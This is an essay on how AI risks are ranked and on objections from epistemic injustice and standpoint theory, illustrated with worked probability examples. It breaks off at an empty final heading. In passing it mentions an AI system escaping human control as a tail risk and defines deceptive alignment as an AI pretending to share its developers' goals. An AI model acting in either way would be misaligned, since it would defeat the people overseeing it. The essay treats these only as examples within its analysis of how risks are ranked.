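# Who Ranks AI Risks: Epistemic Injustice and Standpoint Objections

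## How AI risks are ranked and what critics object to

An AI risk ranking orders the harms that artificial intelligence causes, or might cause, by how much attention or money they deserve. Governments, AI companies and research funders all use such rankings, openly or not, because none of them can deal with every harm at once. Some are present harms, which AI systems already cause, such as a face-recognition match that sends the wrong man to jail, or long hours of badly paid work labelling violent images for training data. Others are tail risks, unlikely outcomes that would do enormous damage, such as mass death or human extinction.

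Some tail risks have precedents. Pandemics have killed millions of people more than once, so epidemiologists can at least argue from past ones. The risk of an event that has never happened, such as an AI system escaping human control and killing millions, is an unprecedented risk. The boundary between tail risk and present harm is less clear than it looks. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) sets out the hypothesis that AI could cause a catastrophe through an accumulation of locally serious disruptions, without any single decisive event.

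The ranking of AI risks became a public quarrel in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) collected some of the angry replies. The law professor Ryan Calo wanted attention on privacy, bias and environmental damage because these things were actually happening. The computer scientist Mark Riedl pointed out that research funding and attention are limited, so concern about extinction takes some of both away from other harms. Other critics asked who was doing the ranking.

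### The parts of a ranking

A ranking has five parts: a list of risks, a severity scale, a likelihood estimate, a rule for combining severity with likelihood, and the decisions people base on the result.

A ranking of AI risks leaves out any harm that isn't on the compilers' list, and it also depends on how they divide that list. Compilers usually start from existing catalogues or ask experts and stakeholders. Under international standards, they should consider affected communities, the groups a system harms whether or not they use it, but Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that methods for involving these groups remain limited or little used. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a list of 24 risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of AI experts. One entry, weapons and cyberattacks, ranges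 from state programmes for autonomous weapons to lone individuals misusing off-the-shelf tools. If the compilers had split this entry in two, each half might have ranked lower than the whole.

Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened. Saeri and colleagues use five levels, and the top one covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or something like a worldwide collapse of democracy. They concede that outcomes on the same level may not be equally bad. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses one AI company's framework that sets the threshold for severe harm at thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ten thousand wrongful arrests would fall below that threshold if nobody was injured.

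Likelihood is the probability that a harm happens within a stated period. The period matters because a 1% chance over five years is far worse than a 1% chance over a century. A harm that is already happening has a likelihood of 100%, and the open question is how many people it reaches. An unprecedented risk has no past frequency from which to estimate its likelihood. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that actuarial statistics exist for asteroid strikes but not for an AI catastrophe.

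Rankers use expert opinion instead of counting events. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, reports that AI researchers surveyed in late 2024 gave a median estimate of 10%, and a mean of 18.3%, for the probability of human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power. Saeri and colleagues cite a tournament whose forecasters put the probability of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. The questions differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Saeri and colleagues say their own probabilities also summarise what experts believe and do not come from counting events.

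The most common way to combine likelihood and impact is to multiply them. Under ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, organisations give priority to the risks with the largest likelihood-weighted impact. Sætra and Danaher recommend a looser tool, the risk matrix, which plots likelihood against impact. They tentatively place extinction by runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and algorithmic bias at extremely high likelihood and lower impact, but warn that proper analysis could change both placements. Users of such a matrix must decide for themselves whether to put the more likely or the more severe risks first.

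Some rules also count how exposed and vulnerable people are to a harm. Jecker and colleagues cite a formula from hazard analysis that multiplies hazard by exposure and vulnerability. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, makes the related argument that current ideas of existential risk from AI underrate how unequally exposure and vulnerability are divided between rich countries and the Global South (the countries of Africa, Latin America and much of Asia and Oceania, which are outside the centres of AI development).

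Narratives about AI risk shape funding priorities and regulation, according to *The Stories We Govern By* (2025). AI companies, as Ziosi and colleagues describe, mostly set capability thresholds, levels of performance at which a model triggers extra safeguards. Companies use these thresholds as a proxy for risk, but the thresholds give no likelihood of harm and are poorly suited to harms that a model's performance does not reveal, such as violations of basic rights. A company that tests for some dangers and not others has in effect ranked the tested ones higher. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to estimate risk as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. However, a high rank does not by itself determine what to do. Saeri and colleagues did not ask their experts how easy each risk would be to reduce, and spending on a risk halfway down a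 list may do more good than spending the same amount on the one at the top.

### A worked example

Take two invented risks over the same ten years. A present harm is certain to kill 10,000 people. A tail risk would kill 10 million people if it happened. The expected deaths from each are its likelihood multiplied by its death toll, so the present harm has 1 × 10,000 = 10,000. The tail risk depends on the likelihood that someone assigns to it:

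| Likelihood of the tail risk | Its expected deaths | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000,000 | Tail risk |
| 1% | 100,000 | Tail risk |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | Equal |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | Present harm |

If the tail risk has a 1% likelihood, it has ten times the expected deaths of the present harm. Below 0.1%, the present harm has more. The break-even likelihood is the death toll of the present harm, which is certain, divided by the death toll of the tail risk if it occurs.

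If one panel estimates a 1% likelihood for a tail risk that would kill 10 million people, and another estimates 0.05%, choosing the second panel lowers the estimate of expected deaths from 100,000 to 5,000. That moves the risk from first place to second in the ranking, but no record of past events can show which panel is closer to the truth.

The death toll of the present harm deserves the same suspicion. If the figure of 10,000 came only from countries with good records, and health workers elsewhere report another 40,000 deaths, the total rises to 50,000 and the break-even likelihood rises to 0.5%. A tail risk with a likelihood of 0.3% and 30,000 expected deaths then falls from first to second, even though the health workers offered no view on it.

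The method is hard to apply to extinction because almost any probability that a panel is willing to write down will rank it first. With about 8 billion people alive, extinction outranks a certain 10,000 deaths if its probability exceeds one in 800,000. Some philosophers also count the people who would never be born, which lowers that threshold further. The argument then shifts from the probability to how harms are measured and ranked. *Democratising Risk*, for instance, objects to the dominant definition of existential risk as a loss of vast quantities of value, because that definition rests on ethical assumptions that most people do not share.

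### The objection as separate claims

The strongest short version of the objection is that a narrow and privileged group decides which AI harms come first, discounts what other people know, and produces worse or unjust rankings as a result. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Critics object that a narrow group judges AI's risks. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) records the complaint that "a homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" dominates the conversation. Jecker and colleagues extend the complaint to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible on the best available evidence. They cite a magazine's portrait of its typical member as a university-educated white man in his twenties from North America or Europe. They also see a conflict of interest, since AI companies that offer guidance on AI's dangers profit from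 AI. Company leaders' essays present people in poor countries as AI's great beneficiaries, but *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) points out that these people have no part in defining which risks are acceptable. Anyone can check how narrow the group is by looking at its members' names, employers and funders.

One objection is that the group ranking AI risks discounts what other people tell it. When prejudice is the cause, the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls this testimonial injustice, which *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) defines as an unfair deficit of credibility owing to the hearer's prejudice. Counting who is in the group cannot establish this injustice, because rankers from one narrow group may have believed reports from people quite unlike themselves, while a mixed panel may have ignored them. Other writers use the wider notion of epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone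 as a knower. Mollema (2025) counts the exclusion of the Global South from AI governance among its sources. In this wider sense, rankers can wrong people by never asking them.

*The ranking is worse or unjust as a result.* Some harms arise only for users and affected groups, according to *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), so a panel of researchers and developers may miss them. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) goes further and argues that the most marginalised have a privileged ability to recognise harm and injustice. This is in the spirit of standpoint theory, the view that social position shapes what people can know, sometimes to the advantage of the disadvantaged. But an ability to recognise harm does not by itself give a reason to trust anyone's estimate of a future probability.

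Critics often add that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. This is a causal claim, and it could be false even if the rest of their objection is true. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges it premise by premise. One premise is that talk of extinction lets technology executives dominate policy debates, but the executives probably owe their prominence to power and resources they already had. If so, ranking extinction lower would not reduce their influence.

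### The reply about likelihood

Defenders of the rankings answer that social position cannot settle how likely an unprecedented event is, because nobody has lived through it. Its probability depends on what future systems will be able to do, whether developers can control them and what attackers would do with them, and an argument about any of these is good or bad whoever makes it. They argue that someone who thinks 1% is too high should therefore find the mistake in the reasoning behind it, since the panel's demographics do not by themselves justify lowering the figure to 0.05%.

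This seems right, but it applies to the defenders too. If social position cannot settle the question, neither can a job at an AI laboratory, so an engineer who puts the risk at 1% has to argue for that figure just as a critic who puts it at 0.05% does. A conflict of interest does not refute an estimate, though it is a good reason to want a second one from someone else.

The reply also defends only one number in the worked example, the likelihood of the tail risk, and only against one kind of objection. It does not defend the figure of 10,000 deaths, the severity scale or the list. Even the likelihood may be partly open to that objection. If catastrophe can build up from smaller disruptions, particular people are experiencing those disruptions now, and their reports are evidence of how fast the damage is growing.

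### Wronged people and wrong rankings

Calling a ranking unjust can be a moral complaint that its makers wronged people, or a loose way of making the epistemic complaint that the order is probably mistaken. Either complaint can apply without the other.

In the health workers example, a panel that dismisses the 40,000 deaths they report because it thinks little of clinics in poor countries has wronged them. But if the tail risk really is 1%, the panel's ranking is still correct, because that risk would cause 100,000 expected deaths against 50,000. Another panel might hear everyone with respect, but if its members all learned about AI from the same few books, they might settle on 1% where better reasoning would have given 0.01%. That panel has wronged nobody, but its ranking is reversed. Saeri and colleagues note that their own survey may have a similar problem, since experts who volunteer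 to answer questions about AI risk may be more worried than experts in general.

The complaints are related. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), which is about testimony from AI systems, argues that discounting testimony because of the speaker's category, rather than its evidential features, can fail to track the truth, even apart from any injustice. Prejudice of this kind discards evidence, so if a panel has dismissed reports of a harm on those grounds, its figure for that harm is probably too low. One can then calculate whether the error is large enough to change the ranking.

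The complaints also call for different remedies. A mistaken ranking needs better numbers, whoever supplies them, but a panel that has wronged people owes them something even if all its numbers are right. Sætra and Danaher draw a related distinction between evaluating a particular risk and the politics of risk. Some critics hold that debating a risk at all privileges certain perspectives and futures, so even an accurate probability could do harm through the attention it draws.

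### Questions to put to a ranking

The order of these questions matters, because nobody can tell whether a panel discounted testimony before settling what discounting would look like.

1. What would an epistemic injustice look like in this ranking: whom might its makers have disbelieved, failed to understand or never asked?
2. How much does the objection claim for disadvantaged social positions, and does it need to claim that much?
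3. Who made the ranking, who chose them and who paid?
4. Which harms does it count as severe, and which does its scale leave out?
5. Did affected people report something relevant, and did the rankers discount it because of who was speaking?
6. Would other people put the same risks in a different order?
7. What can experience of present harms show about an event that has never happened?
8. Do technologists judge such events any better than other people do?
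9. If the ranking is at fault, does it need different people, a different scale, a different rule or several rankings side by side?

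## What epistemic injustice would look like in a risk ranking

In *Testimonial Injustice*, the first chapter of her book on epistemic injustice, Fricker (2007) argues that a hearer should give a speaker as much credibility as the evidence that he is telling the truth supports. A speaker who gets less has a credibility deficit. Fricker calls the deficit a testimonial injustice only when prejudice caused it, and she is mainly concerned with prejudice about social identity, such as race, class or sex.

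Fricker's central example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In Alabama in 1935, a court tries Tom Robinson, a black man, for the rape of a white girl. His lawyer shows that whoever beat her led with his left fist and that Robinson's left arm is disabled, but the all-white jury convicts him. On Fricker's reading, the jurors sincerely find him guilty because racial stereotypes shape how they hear him. She adds that a stereotype can steer people who do not consciously believe it. So the makers of an AI risk ranking may honestly believe that they took everyone seriously and still be wrong.

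Many credibility deficits have nothing to do with prejudice. Fricker imagines an ethicist who looks up a man she is talking to, finds his name under medical sciences, and takes his views on moral philosophy less seriously. He is in fact a medical ethicist. Fricker considers this an honest mistake, and says that even a hopelessly careless search would not have made it a testimonial injustice, because there is nothing ethically bad in the ethicist's judgment of him. She concedes that this is largely a point about terminology. A panel that loses a file of complaints from Nairobi will produce the same ranking as one that throws the file out because of where it came from, but only the second panel commits a testimonial injustice.

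The prejudice can also be local. Fricker describes referees at a science journal who dogmatically dislike one research method, and scientists at a conference who dismiss philosophers of science as out of touch. She counts both as testimonial injustices but calls them incidental, because the prejudice does not affect other parts of its targets' lives. The injustice to Robinson is systematic, because the prejudice that discredits his word also harms him at work and before the law.

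Both sides of the AI debate could use the distinction between incidental and systematic injustice. Forecasters who dismiss interview studies because they dislike the method may commit an incidental injustice against the interviewers, and a systematic one against the people interviewed if they also think little of those people. Researchers who worry about extinction could also complain of an incidental injustice if other academics dismiss them as science-fiction enthusiasts without reading their arguments. Fricker warns against belittling incidental injustices. The distinction doesn't affect a ranking's accuracy, because the evidence is missing either way.

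### Prejudice or a fair discount

A panel may have good reasons to give a report little weight, such as a speaker who knows nothing about the subject, a weak argument, or a small sample. Since nobody can observe prejudice directly, the most useful check is whether the panel applied the same standard to people it was unlikely to be prejudiced against.

Suppose a panel sets aside twelve interviews with data labellers because twelve is too few. That is a fair reason if the panel would also set aside a survey of twelve laboratory directors. If the panel included the directors' answers in its ranking, sample size was not the reason, or not the only one. Lack of expertise is a little more complicated as a reason, because expertise depends on the question. A data labeller may have no idea what AI models will be able to do in 2035 and still know a great deal about how the work affects people now.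 A weak argument is the easiest reason to check, since the panel can write down which step fails and let others examine it.

If the records don't have enough detail for this, panel members could test themselves. Half could read a report attributed to a hospital in Boston, and the other half the same report attributed to a clinic in Lagos. Both versions should give the source the same track record, because it is reasonable to trust a source that has been right before. If members still rate the clinic's version lower, they have found a credibility deficit that the evidence does not explain, though a single panel is usually too small for the result to be more than suggestive.

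Self-interest can look like prejudice. In *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) treat officials' dismissal of residents' complaints about foul tap water in Flint, Michigan, as testimonial injustice. But they also mention that politicians concealed an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease to protect reputations. An official who believes a complaint and lies to conceal it has not given the speaker too little credibility. An AI company that buries reports of harm may be doing the same, but critics would need to show that it knew the reports were true.

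These comparisons may also miss some injustices. Luzzi, in *Testimonial Injustice Without Credibility Deficit (or Excess)*, argues that a hearer can do a speaker testimonial injustice while giving her exactly the credibility she merits. For example, a panel's prejudice and an unrelated mistake could cancel out, giving the Lagos clinic the right weight by luck and leaving the order of the risks unchanged. Intuitions differ about whether such a panel wrongs anyone. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* records a disagreement between its two writers about whether an algorithm's biased estimate of a Black defendant's risk of reoffending would have wronged her if nobody had acted on it or made it known.

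### What prejudice costs the hearer

Fricker points out that a prejudiced hearer may miss knowledge. To illustrate how much, suppose a panel thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI triage tool is sending dangerously ill patients home. Nurses who work with such tools report this danger 80% of the time when it is real and 20% of the time when it is not. One nurse then reports the danger.

Out of 1,000 such tools, 100 are dangerous, and nurses report 80 of them. Nurses also mistakenly report 180 of the 900 safe tools. Since 80 of the 260 reports are correct, a fair panel should raise its estimate that a reported tool is dangerous from 10% to about 31%.

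A likelihood ratio shortens the same calculation. It is the chance of hearing the report if the harm is real divided by the chance of hearing it if the harm is not real, which here is 80/20 = 4. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by 4 gives odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of 4/13 ≈ 31%.

Suppose the panel looks down on these nurses and uses a ratio of 1.5, which amounts to believing they would raise the alarm about 53% of the time when nothing was wrong. The odds become 1.5 to 9, a probability of 1/7, or about 14%. If a dangerous tool would kill 10,000 people, the expected deaths are about 3,100 for the fair panel and about 1,400 for the prejudiced one. Another risk with 2,000 expected deaths would rank below the triage tool on the fair panel's list and above it on the prejudiced panel's.

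Further reports widen the gap at first, provided that the nurses have not copied one another:

| Independent reports | Fair panel (ratio 4) | Prejudiced panel (ratio 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 31% | 14% |
| 2 | 64% | 20% |
| 3 | 88% | 27% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 56% |

The fair panel thinks the danger is more likely than not after two reports, while the prejudiced panel needs six to reach the same conclusion. But the prejudiced panel still raises its estimate after every report, so its members may well feel that they are listening.

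This arithmetic doesn't show that anyone is prejudiced. If the nurses are that unreliable, 1.5 is the right ratio and a panel that uses 4 is gullible. To find the right ratio, someone would have to check past reports, for instance against hospital records, which is possible only for harms that have happened before. Fricker doubts that any precise ratio can settle how far a hearer should believe a speaker. But the example doesn't need a precise ratio, since any prejudiced discount lowers the estimate.

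### Concepts that are missing or refused

Hermeneutical injustice can begin before anyone gives testimony. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice*, it occurs when a gap in a society's shared means of interpretation unfairly leaves people unable to understand their own experience. Fricker (2006), in *Powerlessness and Social Interpretation*, traces such gaps to unequal power. The standard example is sexual harassment. In the 1970s, before the term existed, Carmita Wood left her job because of a senior man's sexual advances. She gave "personal reasons" when she applied for unemployment insurance, and her claim failed, though the officials may have believed everything on her form.

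In a risk ranking, a gap like this would leave a harm off the list or put it in the wrong category. Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, describes a possible case, which he calls generative hermeneutical erasure. He fears that people who rely on Western-trained language models will gradually lose their own culture's concepts. One of his examples is *okra*, which for the Akan people of Ghana is what gives life to the body. A chatbot can define the word on request, but when Mollema asked ChatGPT what gives life to the body, the answer did not use it. This shows what a chatbot leaves out by default, but not that any Akan speaker has lost a concept.

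Mollema also matches his kinds of epistemic injustice to entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of AI risks. He does not claim the matching is exhaustive, but it leaves out erasure. The closest entry may be unequal performance across groups, which concerns how accurate and effective AI systems are for different people. A chatbot could answer Akan users as accurately as anyone else and still crowd out the concept of *okra*, so a panel that works from the catalogue might rate the risk of inaccurate answers but overlook the loss of such concepts.

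A gap in the ranking's categories is likely to be an injustice if a complaint that fits none of them keeps appearing in free-text answers or interviews, and records show that the people who make it had no part in drawing up the categories. If a harm is so new that engineers have no better words for it than anyone else, the gap is not an injustice, because nobody's exclusion caused it.

Affected people may also have a good concept that the rankers refuse to use, which the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus named wilful hermeneutical ignorance in 2012. For example, a labellers' association might submit a harm with a name and a definition, and the compilers might file it under "bias" without comment. They may have had a decent reason, such as the definition being too vague to score or duplicating another entry. Their written reasons would help to settle this, and so would their treatment of new terms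 from their own circle. If "deceptive alignment" (an AI system pretending to share its developers' goals) went straight onto the list, the compilers did not reject the association's term just for being new. However, refusing a concept is different from rejecting a theory that comes with it. A compiler can understand Mollema's claim that AI systems colonise other ways of knowing and think it false.

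### Silence and exclusion

In a 2011 article, the philosopher Kristie Dotson described two ways people are silenced. In testimonial quieting, an audience does not recognise the speaker as someone who knows anything. In testimonial smothering, the speaker holds back because she expects the audience to reject or misunderstand her. Dotson works in a Black feminist tradition that had explored ideas like Fricker's before Fricker did, and Kay and colleagues report the criticism that Fricker did not fully acknowledge that tradition.

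Quieting is close to testimonial injustice, and the same comparisons should detect it. Smothering is harder to detect because it leaves no report for anyone to discount. If a consultation receives no complaints from data labellers, the labellers may have had none, or they may have decided that complaining was pointless.

In the triage example, if nurses report a real danger 80% of the time, their silence should lower the panel's estimate from 10% to under 3%. But suppose the nurses expect nobody to listen, and so report a danger only 20% of the time when it is real and 5% of the time when it is not. A report from them still has a likelihood ratio of 4, but their silence should lower the estimate only to about 8.6%. A panel that mistakes these nurses for outspoken ones will underrate the danger about threefold when they stay silent, even if it would have believed any report they made. To find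 out which case it faces, the panel could compare what the nurses say in the consultation with what they tell an interviewer they trust, in their own language.

Christopher Hookway argued in 2010 that people can suffer an injustice as participants in an inquiry, even if nobody doubts their word. Mollema's taxonomy includes this as participatory injustice, described as barring someone from an epistemic practice such as a conversation or scientific research. A panel might believe every story it collects from people whom AI has harmed, but never let them add a risk to the list or question the severity scale, because it thinks of them as sources rather than colleagues.

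A panel of fifteen may leave people out because it cannot include everybody and its organisers invited people they knew. That is a poor way to choose a panel, but it is not necessarily prejudice. Invitation lists and selection criteria are better evidence of prejudice than the final membership, because they show whom the organisers considered. The clearest sign would be that they refused someone whose experience matched an accepted candidate's.

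### Too much credibility

Critics of AI risk rankings often object more that rankers believe some people too readily than that they ignore others. Fricker doesn't think excess credibility is normally a testimonial injustice, because it doesn't insult the person who receives it. She also argues that credibility is not generally in short supply, so people don't have to compete for it. She makes an exception for a member of a ruling elite whom people flatter for so long that he becomes closed-minded, since he may have suffered a cumulative injustice himself.

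José Medina has objected that hearers judge credibility by comparison, so giving one speaker too much can mean giving another too little. He seems to be right about the effect on rankings. Only one risk can come first, and Fricker herself calls Robinson's trial a zero-sum contest between his word and his accuser's. If a panel gives a laboratory director's warning a ratio of 4 when it deserves 1.5, the risk she warns of rises from 10% to 31% when it should have reached 14%. It may then rank above the triage tool, even though the panel believed the nurses exactly as much as it should have. It is less clear whether the panel has wronged the nurses as knowers, which probably depends on whether a prejudice about who counts as an expert produced the inflated figure.

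The innocent explanation is that the director deserves the extra credibility because she knows more. One can test this by checking whether the panel also deferred to her outside her field. Fricker describes a family doctor whose patients expect him to answer questions that only a specialist could answer properly. An engineer who understands how models behave may be in the same position when a panel asks how governments would respond to a catastrophe.

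Emmalon Davis has argued that giving someone too much credibility can wrong her when it comes from a stereotype about her group. On an AI panel, the person most likely to be wronged this way is the only member from the Global South, whom the others treat as an authority on several continents. Mollema takes a related example from Pohlhaus, in which people expect scholars from the Global South to know everything about the cultures they come from, as though that knowledge took no work to acquire. The panel's minutes would show whether the other members ask her about her own field or about Africa as a whole.

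### How AI scholars have extended the idea

Most writing on epistemic injustice and AI concerns what AI systems do to people, and says little about how people rank AI risks. Kay and colleagues describe four forms of epistemic injustice involving generative AI. Generative AI can repeat the prejudices in its training data, and people can use it to fabricate offensive falsehoods. Generative AI can also misrepresent marginalised people because it lacks the concepts to interpret their experience, and it can give some people worse access to information than others, for instance because of their language. Mollema adopts all four, adds erasure, and fits them into a general scheme with seven main classes.

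A ranking can include these harms, but they don't show that the ranking itself is unjust. A panel could put all five at the top of its list and still despise the people who suffer from them. The harms could affect the ranking itself if the panel used a language model to sift reports, because Kay and colleagues expect such models to reproduce the voices that already dominate online.

The extension most relevant to rankings is the exclusion of the Global South from AI governance. Mollema counts it as a source of epistemic injustice but gives it no class of its own, and participatory injustice seems the nearest fit. It can fall under his general definition, which covers anything that involves wronging someone as a knower. Without further facts, it does not fit Fricker's account of testimonial injustice, which requires a speaker. If nobody from a country addresses the panel, the panel has no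 testimony to discount. Under-representation alone is therefore not testimonial injustice, but it comes much closer if the organisers left people out because they assumed that their word was worth little.

Fricker has since accepted that epistemic injustice can also be distributive, meaning that someone receives less than a fair share of a good such as education or expert advice. Critics could argue that a say in the ranking is such a good. They would not have to prove prejudice, but they would have to define a fair share. If the organisers allocated panel seats by population, the Global South would have most of them, but it would probably have fewer if they went by the number of AI researchers. The organisers could also give seats to the people most exposed to harm, but then they would need to know which harms to count before the panel met.

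## What standpoint theory claims and which version the objection needs

A panel that hears a data labeller without prejudice still has to decide how much she is likely to know. Critics of AI risk rankings often answer with standpoint theory, which holds that disadvantaged people may know some things better than others do. Its defenders disagree about which things these are, how much better disadvantaged people know them, and whether outsiders can learn them too. Depending on the answers, the theory gives a panel a reason to consult labellers or to let them decide the ranking.

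### Where the theory came from

Marxists held that workers could understand capitalism better than the people who owned the factories. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, feminist theorists extended this idea of a proletarian standpoint to women, and then to other groups without social or economic privilege. The best-known early version is *The Feminist Standpoint* (1983), by the political philosopher Nancy Hartsock. Under the sexual division of labour, women contribute to subsistence and raise children, and Hartsock thought that reflecting on this work could reveal social relations that men in power see only in distorted form. She claimed that women's lives were enough to begin constructing a feminist standpoint, though not to complete one.

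In 1986 the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins described Black women as "outsiders within". Black domestic workers, for example, saw white families at close range but never belonged to them. Donna Haraway argued in 1988 that all knowledge comes from some particular position. She preferred the standpoints of subjugated people because they "seem to promise" more adequate and objective accounts of the world (quoted in Toole 2023, *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*). This is a weaker claim than saying that those standpoints always provide such accounts.

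The philosopher Sandra Harding turned standpoint theory into advice for researchers, which she called strong objectivity. Scientists check one another's work, but they are unlikely to notice an assumption they all share. Harding recommends starting some research from the lives of marginalised people, where the assumption may no longer be taken for granted. For example, a group of engineers could debate whether a tail risk has a likelihood of 1% or 0.5% without noticing that their severity scale leaves out wrongful arrests.

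In *Why Standpoint Matters*, Wylie (2003) gave a cautious version of the theory's central claim. In this version, people subject to domination *may* know different things from privileged people, or know *some* things better, because of what they typically experience and how they understand it.

### Three theses and how each is supposed to work

Standpoint theorists usually combine three theses, which a critic can accept or reject separately.

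The situated knowledge thesis is that what people know depends partly on their social position. Everyone's position affects what happens to them, and therefore what evidence they get and which concepts they learn for describing it. An engineer at an AI company knows how a model behaves in testing, and a labeller knows what a ten-hour shift of violent images does to her sleep. The thesis does not imply that either position is better.

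The inversion thesis adds that some disadvantaged positions give an epistemic advantage, meaning that people in them are better placed to know certain things. Theorists offer several mechanisms. One is exposure, since people who often experience a harm have more evidence about it. Toole's example is a planner without disabilities who is contracted to make a city block accessible and would do well to ask wheelchair users. A second is the need to understand the powerful. A courier whose pay depends on an app has to learn what makes it cut her hours, while the managers who bought the app can get by without knowing anything about her. The third is incentive, because people who suffer from a harm gain more by finding out how it works than people who profit from it do.

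Toole draws on the philosophy of disagreement to define an epistemic advantage. Suppose two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. How much each should doubt her own answer depends on whether the other is her peer, roughly someone equally likely to be right. On one account, peers have equally good evidence and are equally competent at reasoning from it. On Toole's definition, someone has an epistemic advantage if she is superior in one of these respects. So a panel that wants to know whether labellers have an advantage over it can ask what evidence they have that it lacks, or what they have learned to notice that it overlooks.

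According to the achievement thesis, nobody gets a standpoint automatically. A standpoint here is a critical understanding of how power shapes people's beliefs, including one's own, and people reach it by reflecting together. Suppose a benefits office wrongly accuses a woman of fraud. Alone, she may assume she filled in a form badly. If she compares letters with forty other accused claimants and finds that they had all recently moved house, she has grounds to suspect that the office's software treats a change of address as a sign of fraud. Toole compares this process, which feminists call consciousness-raising, to the training that makes someone an expert.

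The comparison implies that outsiders can train too. Toole thinks that only marginalised people have the advantages that come directly from a marginalised position, and that even they do not always have them. But a man can achieve a feminist standpoint, and being a woman does not guarantee one. On this account, an engineer who spent two years studying the claimants' letters with them might understand the software's failures as well as they do.

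### Why a privileged person might refuse to know

If some people have an incentive to learn about a harm, others may have an incentive not to. Kinney and Bright's *Risk Aversion and Elite-Group Ignorance* models a privileged man who rationally turns down free information about his privilege. This is surprising because the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected value never expects to do worse by taking free information before choosing.

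In their example John, who is white, needs to travel by train. A ticket costs $50. He could borrow his roommate's pass for free, but if a conductor examines it closely he will be fined $250. John thinks there is a 20% chance that the checks are biased in favour of white passengers. If they are, his chance of a close check is 10%, and if they are not, it is 50%, which makes his overall chance 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 42%. Using the pass would cost him 0.42 × $250 = $105 on average, so he buys a ticket.

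Now suppose John can find out for free whether the checks are biased. If they are, the pass costs him $25 on average, so he will use it. If they are not, the pass costs $125 on average, so he will buy a $50 ticket. His average cost is then 0.2 × $25 + 0.8 × $50 = $45, $5 less than if he buys a ticket without finding out. If John cares only about averages, he should pay up to $5 for the information.

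Kinney and Bright then make John risk-averse, following the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory that it can be rational to give bad outcomes extra weight. He values a plan by starting from its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of its probability. He values a 50% chance of winning $2 at 0.5² × $2 = 50 cents, while a risk-neutral person would value it at a dollar.

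The worst outcome of finding out first is that John learns of the bias, uses the pass and still gets the fine, so he starts from −$250. He has a 98% chance of doing at least $200 better than that, either because he buys a ticket or because he gets away with the pass. He has an 18% chance (0.2 × 0.9) of doing a further $50 better by travelling free. The value of finding out first is

−250 + 0.98² × 200 + 0.18² × 50 = −$56.30.

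Buying a ticket without asking is worth −$50, so this John would pay up to $6.30 to avoid the information. Compared with buying the ticket, the 2% chance of a fine lowers the plan's value by $7.92, and the 18% chance of a free ride raises it by only $1.62. For the risk-neutral John, the same two chances lower it by $4 and raise it by $9.

| John's option | Value if risk-neutral | Value if risk-averse |
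|---|---|---|
| Buy a ticket without asking | −$50 | −$50 |
| Use the pass, knowing the checks are biased | −$25 | −$47.50 |
| Use the pass, knowing they are not biased | −$125 | −$187.50 |
| Find out first, then choose | −$45 | −$56.30 |

The risk-averse John would use the pass if he learned of the bias, because −$47.50 is slightly better than −$50. He avoids the information to stop himself from taking a gamble that looks bad to him now.

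Kinney and Bright contrast him with Kelly, a person of colour with the same attitudes to money and risk. Conductors are so likely to check Kelly's pass closely that she would buy a ticket whatever she learned, and she therefore has no reason to refuse the information. But the information also has no value to her in the model, because it cannot change what she does. This makes the model better at explaining why John would avoid the information than why Kelly would seek it.

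Kinney and Bright stress that the model shows only how such ignorance could arise. To show that it does arise this way, researchers would need evidence that people refuse free information because it might tempt them into risks, and that privileged people overestimate their own chance of punishment. Some criminologists have found that people who have never broken the law overestimate how risky it is. Kinney and Bright know of no study that tests whether members of elite groups overestimate this risk more than others do.

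The result also depends on how likely John thinks he is to face the choice and on how risk-averse he is. Yong, in *Risk, Rationality and (Information) Resistance*, keeps the same numbers but changes the story, so that John must decide whether to intervene when one passenger racially abuses another. If John is certain he will face this choice, he avoids learning whether the abuser would go easier on a white man. If he thinks the chance is only 50%, he prefers to learn, and with these numbers his preference switches at about 61%. If John were only slightly risk-averse, he would want the information even if he were certain to face the choice.

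A panel that ranks AI risks has little in common with John, who avoids information about his own advantage and behaves more honestly as a result, since he pays for his ticket. A panel member who avoids reading about data labellers is hardly protecting herself from a tempting gamble. Another of Kinney and Bright's examples comes closer: employers who learn what some applicants have had to overcome may have to spend more time on each application. Similarly, a panel that reads about unrecorded deaths might have to pay for fieldwork, and it can save the money by not reading. The expense explains this avoidance without any unusual theory of risk. Either way, though, sending more free reports to a reluctant panel may achieve little.

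### Objections and replies

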